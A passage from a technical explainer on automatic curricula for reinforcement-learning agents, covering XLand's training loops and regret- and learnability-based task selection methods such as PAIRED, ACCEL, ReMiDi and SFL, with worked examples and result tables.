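The middle loop adjusts training settings during training instead of fixing them at the start, using a method that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Several networks train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, the system replaces a weaker network with a copy of a stronger one and slightly changes the copy's settings.

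In XLand, each agent has its own thresholds for the task filter, its own learning rate and its own value for one other setting of the learning algorithm. After the first 500 million steps, the system checks every 100 million steps whether one agent should replace another. In the later generations, it compares agents' scores only at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. To replace an agent, a candidate must score at least as high as that agent at all three percentiles, and the sum of its three scores must be more than 1% higher. The agent being replaced must also have kept its place for 250 million steps.

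Suppose that agent A has scores of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, and agent B has 0.35, 0.45 and 0.82. B can replace A because its total is higher (1.62 against 1.55) and none of its scores is lower. Agent C, with 0.60, 0.70 and 0.79, does far better on its hardest goals than A does on A's hardest goals, but it cannot replace A because its median, the third score, is slightly lower. The rule makes it hard for an agent to spread by doing worse in one part of the distribution to do better in another, but it can also slow the spread of a large improvement.

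When B replaces A, the population gains a copy of B's network, settings and current training tasks in place of A's. Each copied setting then has a 50% chance of changing. For example, the learning rate goes up or down by a factor of 1.2, and the share of attempts in which the agent must beat the control policy goes up or down by 0.1. If a stricter filter leads to broader ability, its thresholds will tend to spread through the population, though agents with other thresholds can overtake those using it if it later becomes a hindrance.

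This selection is indirect, because an agent may win through good thresholds, a good learning rate, or a lucky run for its network. The system copies the thresholds, learning rate and network together. It also measures progress on a held-out validation set, so a filter that selects tasks of no wider use should lose to one that selects tasks that teach more general skills.

### New generations

In the outer loop, Stooke and colleagues started each XLand generation with fresh networks because earlier work had found that a new network often learns faster and ends up better if it first imitates one already trained on the same task. The best agent of each generation became the teacher for the next, a form of distillation.

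A new agent learns from its own rewards and, only for its first 4 billion steps, also learns to match the teacher's action probabilities. The new agent chooses its own actions, and the teacher supplies probabilities for the situations it gets into. Imitation pauses on steps just after the new agent has received a reward, so the teacher mainly helps it find rewards and leaves it free to discover better ways of keeping them.

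When a generation ends, its best agent joins the pool of co-players, which at first contains only a player that does nothing and one that acts at random. It also joins the group that determines the reference scores on the validation set. Each new generation therefore trains with stronger co-players and is measured against higher reference scores.

New generations can also have new objectives. In the first two, Stooke and colleagues used *self reward-play*, which pays the agent for changing whether its goal is true. If the goal is to hold the yellow sphere, the agent gets 1 for picking it up, 1 for letting go, 1 for picking it up again, and so on. In symbols, with r(t) for the ordinary reward at step t, the new reward is

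|r(t) − r(t−1)|.

The discount drops to zero after each such reward, so the agent tries to reach the next change as quickly as it can and ignores what comes later.

The ordinary reward makes an inexperienced agent cautious, because the agent cannot see whether it is currently earning points and moving an object might end the reward. Self reward-play encourages the agent to interfere with things. It also creates new problems of suitable difficulty, because an agent that has just changed something has a reasonable chance of changing it back.

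However, such an agent has no reason to keep its goal satisfied. After two generations, the best agent obtained some reward on 91% of test tasks, which Stooke and colleagues call its *participation*. Its median score was 79%, but its score at the 10th percentile was only 23%. The third generation returned to the ordinary reward and soon surpassed these scores. By the fifth, participation was 95%, the median was 112%, and the 10th percentile was 82%.

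The training tasks also changed. From the third generation onwards, the tasks that passed the filter had stronger co-players, more competitive goals and fewer alternative options. They also required the agent to change more things in the world before it could earn a reward. Nobody programmed these trends directly, but the filter may not fully explain them. The pool of co-players grew stronger with each generation, so their average strength would probably have risen somewhat even if the filter had not selected for it.

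### What each part contributed

Stooke and colleagues tested parts of the training method by removing them. To study early training, they trained agents from scratch with a varied pool of co-players. With the task filter and self reward-play, participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps, but it was much lower when they removed the filter, the special discount or all of self reward-play. Without any of these, the agent learned nothing meaningful, as one would expect if most tasks were too hard for it.

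The next experiment resembled the third generation. Agents trained for 20 billion steps, imitating a teacher for the first 4 billion, and the measure was the score at the 10th percentile. Removing population based training lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attention network lowered it by about another 30%. Removing dynamic task generation, with the other aspects held constant, lowered it by about 65%. It is unclear from the description whether the 65% is relative to the full method or to the version without the other two parts. Either way, dynamic task generation made the largest difference.

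The goal-attention network affects how the agent represents its goal, not which tasks it gets. It estimates the value of the complete goal and of each option separately. A perfect player could always pursue only the best option, so the complete goal should be worth at least as much to it as that option. When the network's estimates violate this rule, training pushes its internal state towards its state for the better option. In one test, an agent was taking a black pyramid to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and the agent changed course. The 30% loss without this design suggests that an agent's architecture can hold it back even when it has a good supply of tasks.

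The result for population based training is harder to interpret. Stooke and colleagues compared it with the best of eight agents that had different fixed settings. This was a fair baseline, since one of the eight might have had good thresholds by chance. But fixing the settings also fixed the learning rate and ended the copying of strong networks, so we can't tell from the 20% loss how much the changing thresholds contributed. The loss is also not evidence that a fixed filter stops learning. The runs lasted 20 billion steps, a tenth of the final generation's training, and a filter might become a serious obstacle only later.

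*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a later agent, AdA, which did not use population based training but kept distillation. It could also use an extended version of the task filter, which again clearly beat uniform sampling. Population based training therefore seems less essential than choosing tasks by difficulty, although AdA differed from the 2021 agents in many other ways.

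Finally, Stooke and colleagues tested whether starting a new generation helped. They kept training the fourth generation after choosing its best agent, and compared it with the fifth. After the same amount of further training, the fifth was ahead, both in its best agent and on average, so a lack of training time doesn't explain the difference. The test doesn't show why a new generation helps, because the fifth had a fresh network, a teacher and an additional strong co-player all at once. It also doesn't show that the fourth generation had stopped improving.

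### Does the agent never stop learning?

In their abstract, Stooke and colleagues describe a process that changes tasks and objectives "such that the agent never stops learning". DeepMind's summary uses almost the same words. Elsewhere, both texts qualify this claim by calling the process "potentially open-ended" and naming two limits: the range of tasks the environment can express and the capacity of the agent's network.

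The experiments covered five generations. In the last, each agent trained for 200 billion steps, which would take about 46 days at the reported speed of 50,000 steps a second. Each agent met 3.4 million different tasks, made from roughly 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. It would have attempted each task about 65 times on average if every attempt ran its full length. By count, 700,000 games are a tiny fraction of the 10³⁷ possible games.

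That leaves open whether the task space was close to exhausted. A game with different colours counts as new, but it may teach an experienced agent nothing. Every goal uses the same four relations, and every world uses the same kinds of floor and ramp. At some point, further games might only be variations on ones the agent already knows. The five generations of agents were still improving, so their results can't show where that point lies.

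The evidence on the vanishing learning signal is better. Early training failed without the filter and self reward-play but worked with them, and the filter still made a large difference later. But these comparisons measure scores, so they show that agents learned more from filtered tasks than from unfiltered ones, not how the strength of the signal changed over the 200 billion steps of the last generation.

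Whether the agents had plateaued depends on the measure. Participation could rise almost no further, because the agent already scored on every test task that a human could do. The percentile scores had more room to rise, and they did rise between generations. Learning also clearly continued for a long time within the final agent's generation. In a separate experiment, Stooke and colleagues took 13 versions of that agent, saved every 10 billion steps, and had them play hide and seek against each other. Later versions tended to be better at both hiding and seeking, although the agent had never trained on that game or against its own saved versions.

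The limits that Stooke and colleagues name became clearer when AdA's progress levelled off. Hughes and colleagues judge that with ten times as much computing power, AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended. They point out that larger networks and larger sets of tasks both let AdA cope with a wider range of environments. XLand's loops can change an agent's tasks, its opponents and the network being trained, but only a researcher can add a fifth relation to the goal language or make the next network larger.

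## How do regret-based methods choose tasks, and why can they stall too?

XLand's task filter needed thresholds for "too easy" and "too hard", which population based training had to keep adjusting. Other research replaces the thresholds with one quantity, *regret*, which is the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the agent's own return. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe training as a game between a teacher, which chooses tasks, and a student, which tries to solve them. The developer supplies only the environment's free parameters, such as where walls can go, and the teacher chooses their values. The paper calls this problem *unsupervised environment design*.

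### Three kinds of teacher

Write θ for one setting of the parameters, which is to say one task, and V_θ(π) for the expected return of policy π on it. The regret of π is then

Regret_θ(π) = max over π′ of V_θ(π′) − V_θ(π).

Here are four invented mazes, with a reward that is larger for faster solutions.

| Task | Student's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open room | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
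| Corridor with two turns | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Long labyrinth | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that samples at random spends half its time on the open room and the walled-in goal, where the student has little or nothing to learn. A teacher that looks for the student's lowest return always picks the walled-in goal. One that looks for the highest regret picks the corridor and ignores the walled-in goal, since no agent could do better there than the student does.

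When the student's return on the corridor reaches 0.80, regret there falls to 0.05 and the teacher moves on to the labyrinth. A curriculum can arise this way without anyone ranking the tasks by difficulty. But the order depends on the bonus for speed. Suppose every success earned a reward of 1, and the student solved the corridor 35% of the time and the labyrinth 9%. The regrets would be 0.65 and 0.91, so the teacher would choose the labyrinth first, even though the p(1−p) rule predicts faster learning on the corridor.

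### The minimax-regret guarantee

The main theoretical argument for regret concerns the end of training. If the game between teacher and student reaches a Nash equilibrium, the student's policy minimises

max over θ of Regret_θ(π).

A minimax-regret policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that such a policy solves every solvable task if some single policy can solve them all and if successes and failures fall into clearly separated bands of return.

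One of their examples has five tasks, and a generalist policy earns 75 on each. Five specialists each earn 100 on four tasks and 0 on the remaining one. Random sampling favours a specialist, which averages 80 across the five tasks, compared with 75 for the generalist. But the generalist's largest regret is 25, while each specialist has a regret of 100 on the task it fails. The result is about expected returns, so it doesn't rule out occasional failures. A student that picked a specialist at random before each attempt would average 80 on every task, for a maximum regret of 20, but would fail one attempt in five.

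Nobody has shown that training reaches the equilibrium. The student and the curriculum change in response to each other, so each is learning against a moving target. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) discusses this difficulty. The guarantee also describes how good the student will be at equilibrium, not whether it will keep learning. Learning stops there because neither side has a reason to change.

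### PAIRED: two students and a teacher

The best possible return on a task is usually unknown. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced, estimates it with a second student. One round in a maze environment goes like this:

1. The teacher, also a neural network, places the agent, the goal and then the walls, one at a time.
2. The main student (the *protagonist*) and a second student (the *antagonist*) each attempt the maze several times.
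3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The teacher and the antagonist earn more when the estimate is high, and the protagonist earns more when it is low.

If the antagonist's best return is 0.7 and the protagonist averages 0.1, the regret estimate is 0.6. In an impossible maze both agents score zero, so the teacher earns no reward. The teacher also earns no reward for a solvable maze if the antagonist can't solve it, so an antagonist that stops improving can hold back the whole curriculum. Dennis and colleagues tried using whichever of several students was currently best as the antagonist, but this worked less well, perhaps because the teacher and a fixed antagonist can coordinate.

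Agents trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed labyrinth they had never seen in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents whose teacher minimized their return and 0% for agents trained on randomly sampled mazes. On another hard, unseen maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each rate comes from five trained copies of the method, with ten attempts per copy. In a second experiment, a teacher pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot as it trained. Once the teacher could push at full strength, the return-minimizing teacher drove the robot's reward to zero, while PAIRED kept the task feasible.

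The original comparison between PAIRED and random sampling wasn't quite fair. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the experiments allowed PAIRED up to 50 walls and the random generator only 25. With 50 walls each, random sampling did better than PAIRED, so much of PAIRED's early advantage may have come from denser mazes.

### Prioritized Level Replay

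A method can also leave the generator unchanged and choose among the tasks it has already made. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) stores a score for each task the agent has visited and records when the agent last visited it. Before each attempt, the system either draws a new task or replays an old one.

A task's score rises with the average error in the agent's value estimate, which is its running prediction of the reward still to come. An agent that always fails or always solves a task should predict that outcome correctly, so errors should be largest on tasks it has only begun to solve.

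The chance of replaying task i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i).

P_S gives more weight to tasks with high scores, and P_C to tasks that the agent hasn't tried for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. P_S is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the highest-scoring task has rank 1. On the Procgen games both ρ and β were 0.1. The second-ranked task therefore gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth of the first, and roughly nine in ten replays go to the task currently ranked first. Each attempt also updates the task's score, so a task drops in rank as the agent's predictions improve. Replay beat uniform sampling only when it used both scores and staleness.

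With 200 training tasks per game, the method raised average test returns by 28% over uniform sampling, with significant gains on 10 of the 16 games. Combining it with a method that alters the images the agent sees gave a 76% improvement.

In another experiment, which used mazes with blocked passages, an agent trained on only 6,000 tasks outperformed one trained on tasks sampled uniformly from about 4 billion. For roughly the first 4,000 updates, though, replay did not produce a useful curriculum. Choosing among stored tasks can't help much if they are all too hard.

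DeepMind's AdA used a version of this replay rule, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still do.

### Better results from less training data

The original replay method had no guarantee like PAIRED's. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues supplied one by replacing the prediction-error score with an estimate of regret and by training the agent only on replayed tasks. The agent still attempts new random tasks, but the method uses those attempts only to score the tasks.

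Training on random tasks favours policies that do well on average over policies that do well in the worst case. Let p be the share of training attempts that come from replay. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret can exceed the best achievable value by up to 2(1−p) times the range of possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this limit is 1, which is the largest regret possible, so it guarantees nothing. If all training comes from replay, the excess is zero.

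This assumes the scores are true regrets, but in practice they are estimates. One estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on a task minus the return it is predicted to get. Another is the average of the agent's prediction errors, counting only those where it did better than expected. The first estimate is near zero for any task the agent has never solved, whether impossible or merely hard. Rutherford and colleagues later found that practical estimates are a poor guide to real regret.

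Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on mazes with at most 25 walls. They trained ten agents per method for 250 million steps and tested them on eight kinds of unseen maze.

| Method | Average test return |
|---|---|
| Lowest-return teacher | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 |
| Random sampling | 0.4 |
| Original replay | 0.5 |
| Robust replay | 0.6 |
| Robust replay, 500 million steps | 0.7 |

If the number of updates matters most, the last row is the fairest comparison with the original method, because robust replay uses half its attempts only for scoring. With equal numbers of steps, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is within the margin of error. In a car-racing game, however, robust replay beat the original on 20 copies of Formula One tracks with half as many updates.

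PAIRED failed there because its teacher found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and training on them left the protagonist driving badly even on simple tracks. The teacher could then get a high regret estimate without making the tracks difficult, so they became simpler as training went on.

### ACCEL: editing useful tasks

A replay system can only replay tasks that its generator produces, and randomly placed walls rarely form a long, winding maze. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ACCEL, an algorithm that adds an editing step to robust replay. After the agent trains on a stored task, ACCEL makes a slightly altered copy, perhaps by adding a wall or moving the goal. The agent attempts the copy without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the copy if its estimated regret is high enough. Successive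 edits can build structures that a random generator would almost never produce.

This works if small edits usually change regret only a little, much like the smoothness that XLand's designers wanted. It also helps to start from a simple task, such as an empty room. That isn't possible in some games, because even a task that is easy for the agent may need a complicated design.

In the maze experiments, five agents trained for 20,000 updates. On the held-out mazes, ACCEL had an aggregate success rate close to 100%, while robust replay stayed below 80%. On mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than any in training, ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time and robust replay 25%, and every other method failed.

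ACCEL had a larger lead on a task where a two-legged robot walks over stumps, pits and stairs. It reached almost 75% of the maximum normalised return, nearly three times the figure for robust replay. In a version with fewer terrain settings, ACCEL succeeded in 12% of attempts on extremely difficult ground after 50,000 updates, compared with 1% for robust replay. The share of extremely difficult terrain in ACCEL's store kept growing during training. Parker-Holder and colleagues also separated the effects of editing and simple starting tasks, and found that starting with simple tasks mattered more for the walker than in mazes.

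Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, extends regret to two-player games. It keeps a population of opponents and a separate store of high-regret worlds for each. It searches for pairs of opponents and worlds because choosing the two separately can miss the pair with the highest regret. For example, an opponent that causes high regret on average may cause little in the world that is hardest on average. In experiments, the worlds became more complex over training, with denser walls in a laser-tag game and sharper turns in a racing game.

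These are older results from small networks and narrow task spaces. They show that a good teacher can speed up learning and broaden what the agent can do, but most of the runs lasted for a fixed number of steps or updates, so we can't tell from them whether learning would have continued.

### Regret that no student can remove

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stop early even with a perfect regret-based teacher when the student lacks information it needs to act well.

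Their main example is a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the left or right end of the T, but the student can't see which. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives −1. If the student turns left with probability q, its regret is 2(1−q) when the goal is on the left and 2q when it is on the right. Worst-case regret is lowest at q = ½, where both equal 1, and further training can't reduce it.

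Suppose the generator also makes ordinary mazes, with a maximum reward of 0.9. Their regret can't exceed 0.9, so the teacher will choose T-mazes every time, even if the student hasn't solved any ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a formula that separates the two kinds of regret. For a given mixture of tasks, the student's expected regret is its shortfall from the best single policy for that mixture, plus that policy's own regret. For a student that flips a coin in an equal mixture of T-mazes, the first part is 0 and the second is 1.0. A regret-based teacher chooses tasks using the total, though only the first part can shrink.

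According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), missing information creates irreducible regret only when the situations the agent can't tell apart require conflicting actions. In both T-mazes, the agent starts by walking up the same corridor, so not knowing where the goal is creates no regret until the junction.

Beukman and colleagues give a smaller example that can be worked out exactly. The student sees one of three signals and chooses action A or B. Each signal could come from either of two tasks.

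| Signal | Task | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 5 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

Let a be the probability of choosing A after signal 1. The regret is 0.2a on task 1 and 1.4(1−a) on task 2. The larger of the two is lowest at a = 0.875, where both are 0.175. Signal 2 is the mirror image, so choosing A with probability 0.125 gives the same lowest maximum regret, 0.175. After signal 3, the student can't do better than a coin flip, which has a regret of 1.0.

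Suppose a beginning student flips a coin after every signal. Its regret on tasks 2 and 3 is 0.7, four times what it needs to be. But its worst-case regret is 1.0, on tasks 5 and 6, and no policy could have a lower worst case, so the student is already optimal by the minimax-regret standard. A teacher that always picks the tasks with the highest regret will present only tasks 5 and 6, and the student will never improve on the other four.

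In Beukman and colleagues' 50 runs of this game, the teacher's probability of choosing any of those four tasks fell to zero. The student quickly reached the minimax-regret value but kept performing worse than necessary on the rest.

Of the three meanings of saturation, this is a vanishing learning signal in a task space that isn't exhausted. It would be easy to miss because the student's attempts at a T-maze have mixed outcomes, so the share of groups with equal outcomes would be low. The updates are large, but those from mazes with the goal on the left cancel those from mazes with the goal on the right.

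### Minimax regret in several rounds

The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose is to solve the game, set the finished tasks aside and play again with what remains. In each round:

1. The teacher and student train until they reach equilibrium.
2. The student's behaviour becomes fixed in every situation that can arise on the tasks the teacher used.
3. Those tasks leave the teacher's list, and the next round begins with the others.

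After enough rounds to cover every task, a policy satisfies *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*. In the example with three signals, the first round fixes the coin flip after signal 3 and removes tasks 5 and 6. The highest remaining regret is 0.7, so the teacher turns to the other two signals, and the second round lowers the regret for both to 0.175.

Minimising worst-case regret separately in each situation can increase the student's overall regret. Suppose the student receives a clue that is right 99% of the time and must then bet $100 on which of two tasks it is in. If it always trusts the clue, it gains $98 on average in either task, $2 less than a student that knew the answer. If it instead minimises worst-case regret after seeing the clue, it must allow for the clue being wrong, and the safest choice is a coin flip. Its average gain is then zero and its regret $100. The later rounds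 therefore don't change the student's behaviour in any situation that could have come up in earlier rounds.

Beukman and colleagues prove that the refined policy keeps the original worst-case guarantee and that no round increases the worst regret on the tasks still on the list. The policy may still not achieve the best possible result on those tasks, because some of them begin in situations where its behaviour is already fixed.

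Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates the procedure with several stores of tasks. It runs robust replay on the first store for a set period, then starts another and rejects any task the student can't distinguish from one already stored. They compared it with ordinary robust replay in environments built to contain irreducible regret, giving both methods exact or nearly exact regrets. When half the generated mazes were T-mazes, ordinary replay trained almost entirely on those and did poorly on normal mazes. ReMiDi moved on after its first store and did better.

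In another test, the student had to find the one correct lever out of 64. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, but the teacher could hide the answer, which multiplied the rewards by ten. Guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer is at most 2. ReMiDi and ordinary replay both did no better than chance when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi always chose correctly, while ordinary replay failed because its student had hardly ever trained on such tasks.

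Experiments with four simulated robots gave similar results, measured by the return on ordinary walking after training. Some of the robots' tasks gave a reward of plus or minus 10,000 for a guess about something hidden.

| Robot | Robust replay | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

An agent can still learn useful skills when its teacher gets stuck. In another maze experiment, the teacher could blindfold the agent, and ordinary replay trained the agent almost entirely on mazes where it was blindfolded. This agent still solved many normal mazes, though fewer than the agent trained with ReMiDi.

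ReMiDi has practical drawbacks. In theory, it could need as many rounds as there are tasks. Beukman and colleagues used at most four stores and switched after a fixed time, without checking for equilibrium. To tell whether a new task can be distinguished from earlier ones, their program repeats the student's actions on every task in the earlier stores. This works in a simulator without randomness, but other settings would need a learned model of what the student might see. They also used a single network for all rounds, so later training could disturb behaviour that was supposed to stay fixed.

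### How much does stagnation matter in practice?

Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation hadn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In many of them, one policy can do well on every task, which leaves no irreducible regret. They also suggest that inaccurate regret estimates may have hidden the problem, and they expect stagnation to matter more as the estimates improve.

Regret-based methods can stall even when their regret estimates are inaccurate. One such estimate subtracts the predicted return from the best return so far. After one lucky turn in a T-maze, the best return is 1, but a well-trained agent still predicts 0, so the score stays at 1 for as long as the maze is stored.

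Recent work tries to improve regret estimates. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that existing estimates fail to identify challenging tasks, and propose Maximised Negative Advantage instead. They also return to teachers that build tasks themselves, as in PAIRED. Such a teacher has trouble working out which of its many choices made a task useful, so they reward it more often while it builds. The combination consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. *TRACED* (2025) proposes a different estimate, which takes the environment's transitions into account. A more accurate estimate of total regret should help a teacher find hard but solvable tasks, but it wouldn't show how much of that regret the student can remove.

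Other researchers question the assumption that a teacher can try unlimited tasks. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* describes a teacher that chooses tasks using a summary of the student's abilities, drawn from a set of evaluation tasks. A generative model supplies synthetic training data for the teacher, so the teacher needs fewer real interactions with the student.

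*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) explores better ways to measure a task's novelty. A teacher that favors novel tasks could avoid overusing the same ones, but this depends heavily on how novelty is measured. Each T-maze in the 2024 experiments had unique, randomly generated outer walls, so a measure based on layout alone would have counted every maze as new.

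## Does it work better to train on tasks the agent solves only sometimes?

It often does, most clearly on the tasks that each agent finds hardest. Rutherford and colleagues made the main case for this in 2024. They score a task by its *learnability*, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is the factor that sets the size of the gradient in the one-parameter policy. The proof that this score picks the best tasks covers only two simple learning settings. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), which applies the same score to questions for language models, notes that the proof rests on strong assumptions.

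### Why regret estimates favour mastered tasks

The two usual estimates of regret both depend on V(t), the network's prediction at step t of the return still to come. *Maximum Monte Carlo* is the average over an attempt of

R_max − V(t),

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever earned on the task. *Positive value loss* is the average of

max(A(t), 0),

where A(t) measures how much better the attempt went after step t than the network had predicted.

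Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On a task the agent always solves, R_max is 1. If the network predicts only 0.8, maximum Monte Carlo gives a score of 0.2, although the true regret is 0. On a hard task the agent has never solved, R_max and the prediction are both about 0, so the score is about 0, although the true regret is 1. Positive value loss has the same problem, because the agent sometimes does better than predicted on the first task but never on the second. Mead and colleagues point out that hard tasks tend to go worse than the agent expects, and positive value loss doesn't count errors in that direction.

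Rutherford and colleagues checked this in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot steers around obstacles using laser range readings. They took the best agent trained by level replay with maximum Monte Carlo, collected 2,500 random tasks spread evenly over ten bands of success rate, and had the agent attempt them all again. The maximum Monte Carlo score didn't correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that mastered tasks scored as high as useful ones. The likely cause is that the agent predicts value poorly because the robot sees little of its surroundings.

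The effect on training was large. Agents succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts at the tasks that replay and ACCEL stored, and the average learnability of those tasks was at most 0.02, out of a possible 0.25.

The estimates can also err in the other direction. In the most complex version of Kinetix, a space of generated physics puzzles, *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* found that positive value loss stayed high on tasks with low success rates and low learnability.

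Regret itself can still be a good basis for choosing tasks. In JaxNav, the regret on a solvable task is roughly the agent's failure rate, 1−p, and an agent trained on the solvable tasks with the highest failure rates did as well as one trained on the most learnable tasks. But this method requires knowing which tasks are solvable. Without that knowledge it performed badly, because impossible tasks have the highest failure rate.

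### Sampling For Learnability

The algorithm that Rutherford and colleagues propose, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), repeats these steps:

1. Generate N random tasks (5,000 by default) and let the current policy attempt each one several times, without learning from the attempts.
2. Estimate p for each task as the share of attempts that succeeded, and calculate p(1−p).
3. Keep the K tasks with the highest scores (1,000 by default).
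4. Train for T updates (50 by default). In each update, a share ρ of the tasks comes from the kept set and the rest are new random ones.
5. Replace the kept set by starting again from step 1.

Here is one round with five invented tasks and K = 2.

| Task | Successes in 10 attempts | p(1−p) | 1−p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Room with two pillars | 8 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Corridor with sharp turns | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
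| Narrow winding passage | 1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Goal behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 1 |

SFL keeps the corridor and the room with pillars. If ρ is 0.5 and the agent trains on eight tasks at a time, about four come from this pair and the rest are new. Practice in the corridor may raise the agent's success rate in the winding passage to 40%. The passage would then score 0.24 and enter a later set. Ranking tasks by 1−p would have put the walled-off goal first.

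Success rates estimated from ten attempts are rough. An agent with a 5% success rate on a task will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, and SFL will then treat the task as impossible.

Random JaxNav tasks were poor training material. SFL's agent succeeded in 69% of attempts at the random tasks SFL sampled, which would mean a learnability of 0.21 if every task had that success rate. The average was 0.01, so the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and failed the others nearly every time. The tasks SFL selected averaged 0.22. By default, SFL fills half of each update with random tasks, but after tuning, Rutherford and colleagues used none in three of their four test domains.

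Much of the benefit seems to come from dropping tasks that the agent always solves or always fails. Giving the same score to every task with a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1 worked less well than scoring tasks by p(1−p), but still beat replay and ACCEL. Moving the peak of the score from p = 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly, while moving it to 0.99 hurt performance badly. Using learnability as the score within the older methods also improved them, which suggests that their regret estimates had been limiting their performance.

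### Testing agents on their own worst tasks

Researchers had usually tested agents on a few hand-designed tasks, which can miss an agent's particular weaknesses. Rutherford and colleagues instead generate 10,000 random but solvable tasks and have the agent attempt each one ten times. They then retest the agent on the α percent of tasks where it did worst and report its average success rate in this second round. Statisticians call this kind of measure the *conditional value at risk*.

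The second round is needed because some tasks look hard only through bad luck. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) give an example in which an agent has exactly a 50% chance of solving each of 2,000 tasks. With four attempts per task, the agent's success rate on the quarter of tasks with the worst results appears to be 19%.

In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar success rates across the whole set of random tasks, but SFL did better on the worst ones for a wide range of α. In Minigrid, a standard maze benchmark, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, but SFL was again clearly better on the worst random mazes. With four robots sharing a JaxNav map, SFL beat every other method on both random and hand-designed maps, while the regret-based methods did not beat uniform sampling. In XLand-Minigrid, a grid world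 modelled on XLand with three million sets of rules, SFL did better than replay and uniform sampling on both average and worst tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability as its score because of these results.

### The cost of the extra attempts

In single-robot JaxNav, SFL uses more steps to choose tasks than to train on them. Each search runs 5,000 tasks for 2,000 steps, or 10 million steps, while the 50 training updates that follow use about 6.6 million.

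The search added little time, because the simulator runs thousands of tasks in parallel on a graphics processor and the search involves no gradient calculations. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with ordinary replay. The robust version of replay, which also makes attempts without learning from them, took 84. In Minigrid, the search took 2.2 of the 37.9 seconds in each cycle. For single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer updates so that every method had similar computing time. They didn't do this with four robots. An SFL run there took about 25 hours on one machine and an ACCEL run took 18, so part of SFL's lead in that setting may come from extra computation.

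With a slow simulator or a physical robot, the search would take far too long. Mead and colleagues therefore try to recognise hard tasks from fewer attempts. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage, compares the highest return the agent expected at any point in an attempt with the return it actually got. If the agent at some point expects a return of 0.8 and then ends with nothing, it has probably missed at least 0.8. A network that overestimates returns would also give high scores to impossible tasks, so they set the score to zero for any task the agent has never solved. The method can then distinguish hard tasks from easy ones with fewer attempts than SFL needs, but like SFL it leaves out possible tasks that the agent can't yet solve.

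### Learning progress and tasks decided by chance

An older idea is to choose tasks by *learning progress*, the recent change in an agent's success rate. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, tested it in Minecraft, where an agent had five minutes to obtain whichever of 107 items it was asked for. For each item they kept two running averages of the success rate, one that responds quickly and one that lags behind. Learning progress is

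|p_fast − p_slow|.

The absolute value matters because it also picks up items that the agent is forgetting. When only increases counted, the agent repeatedly forgot many items and then rediscovered them.

The two scores can disagree completely, as with some of these invented success rates:

| Task | p_slow | p_fast | p(1−p), from p_fast | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
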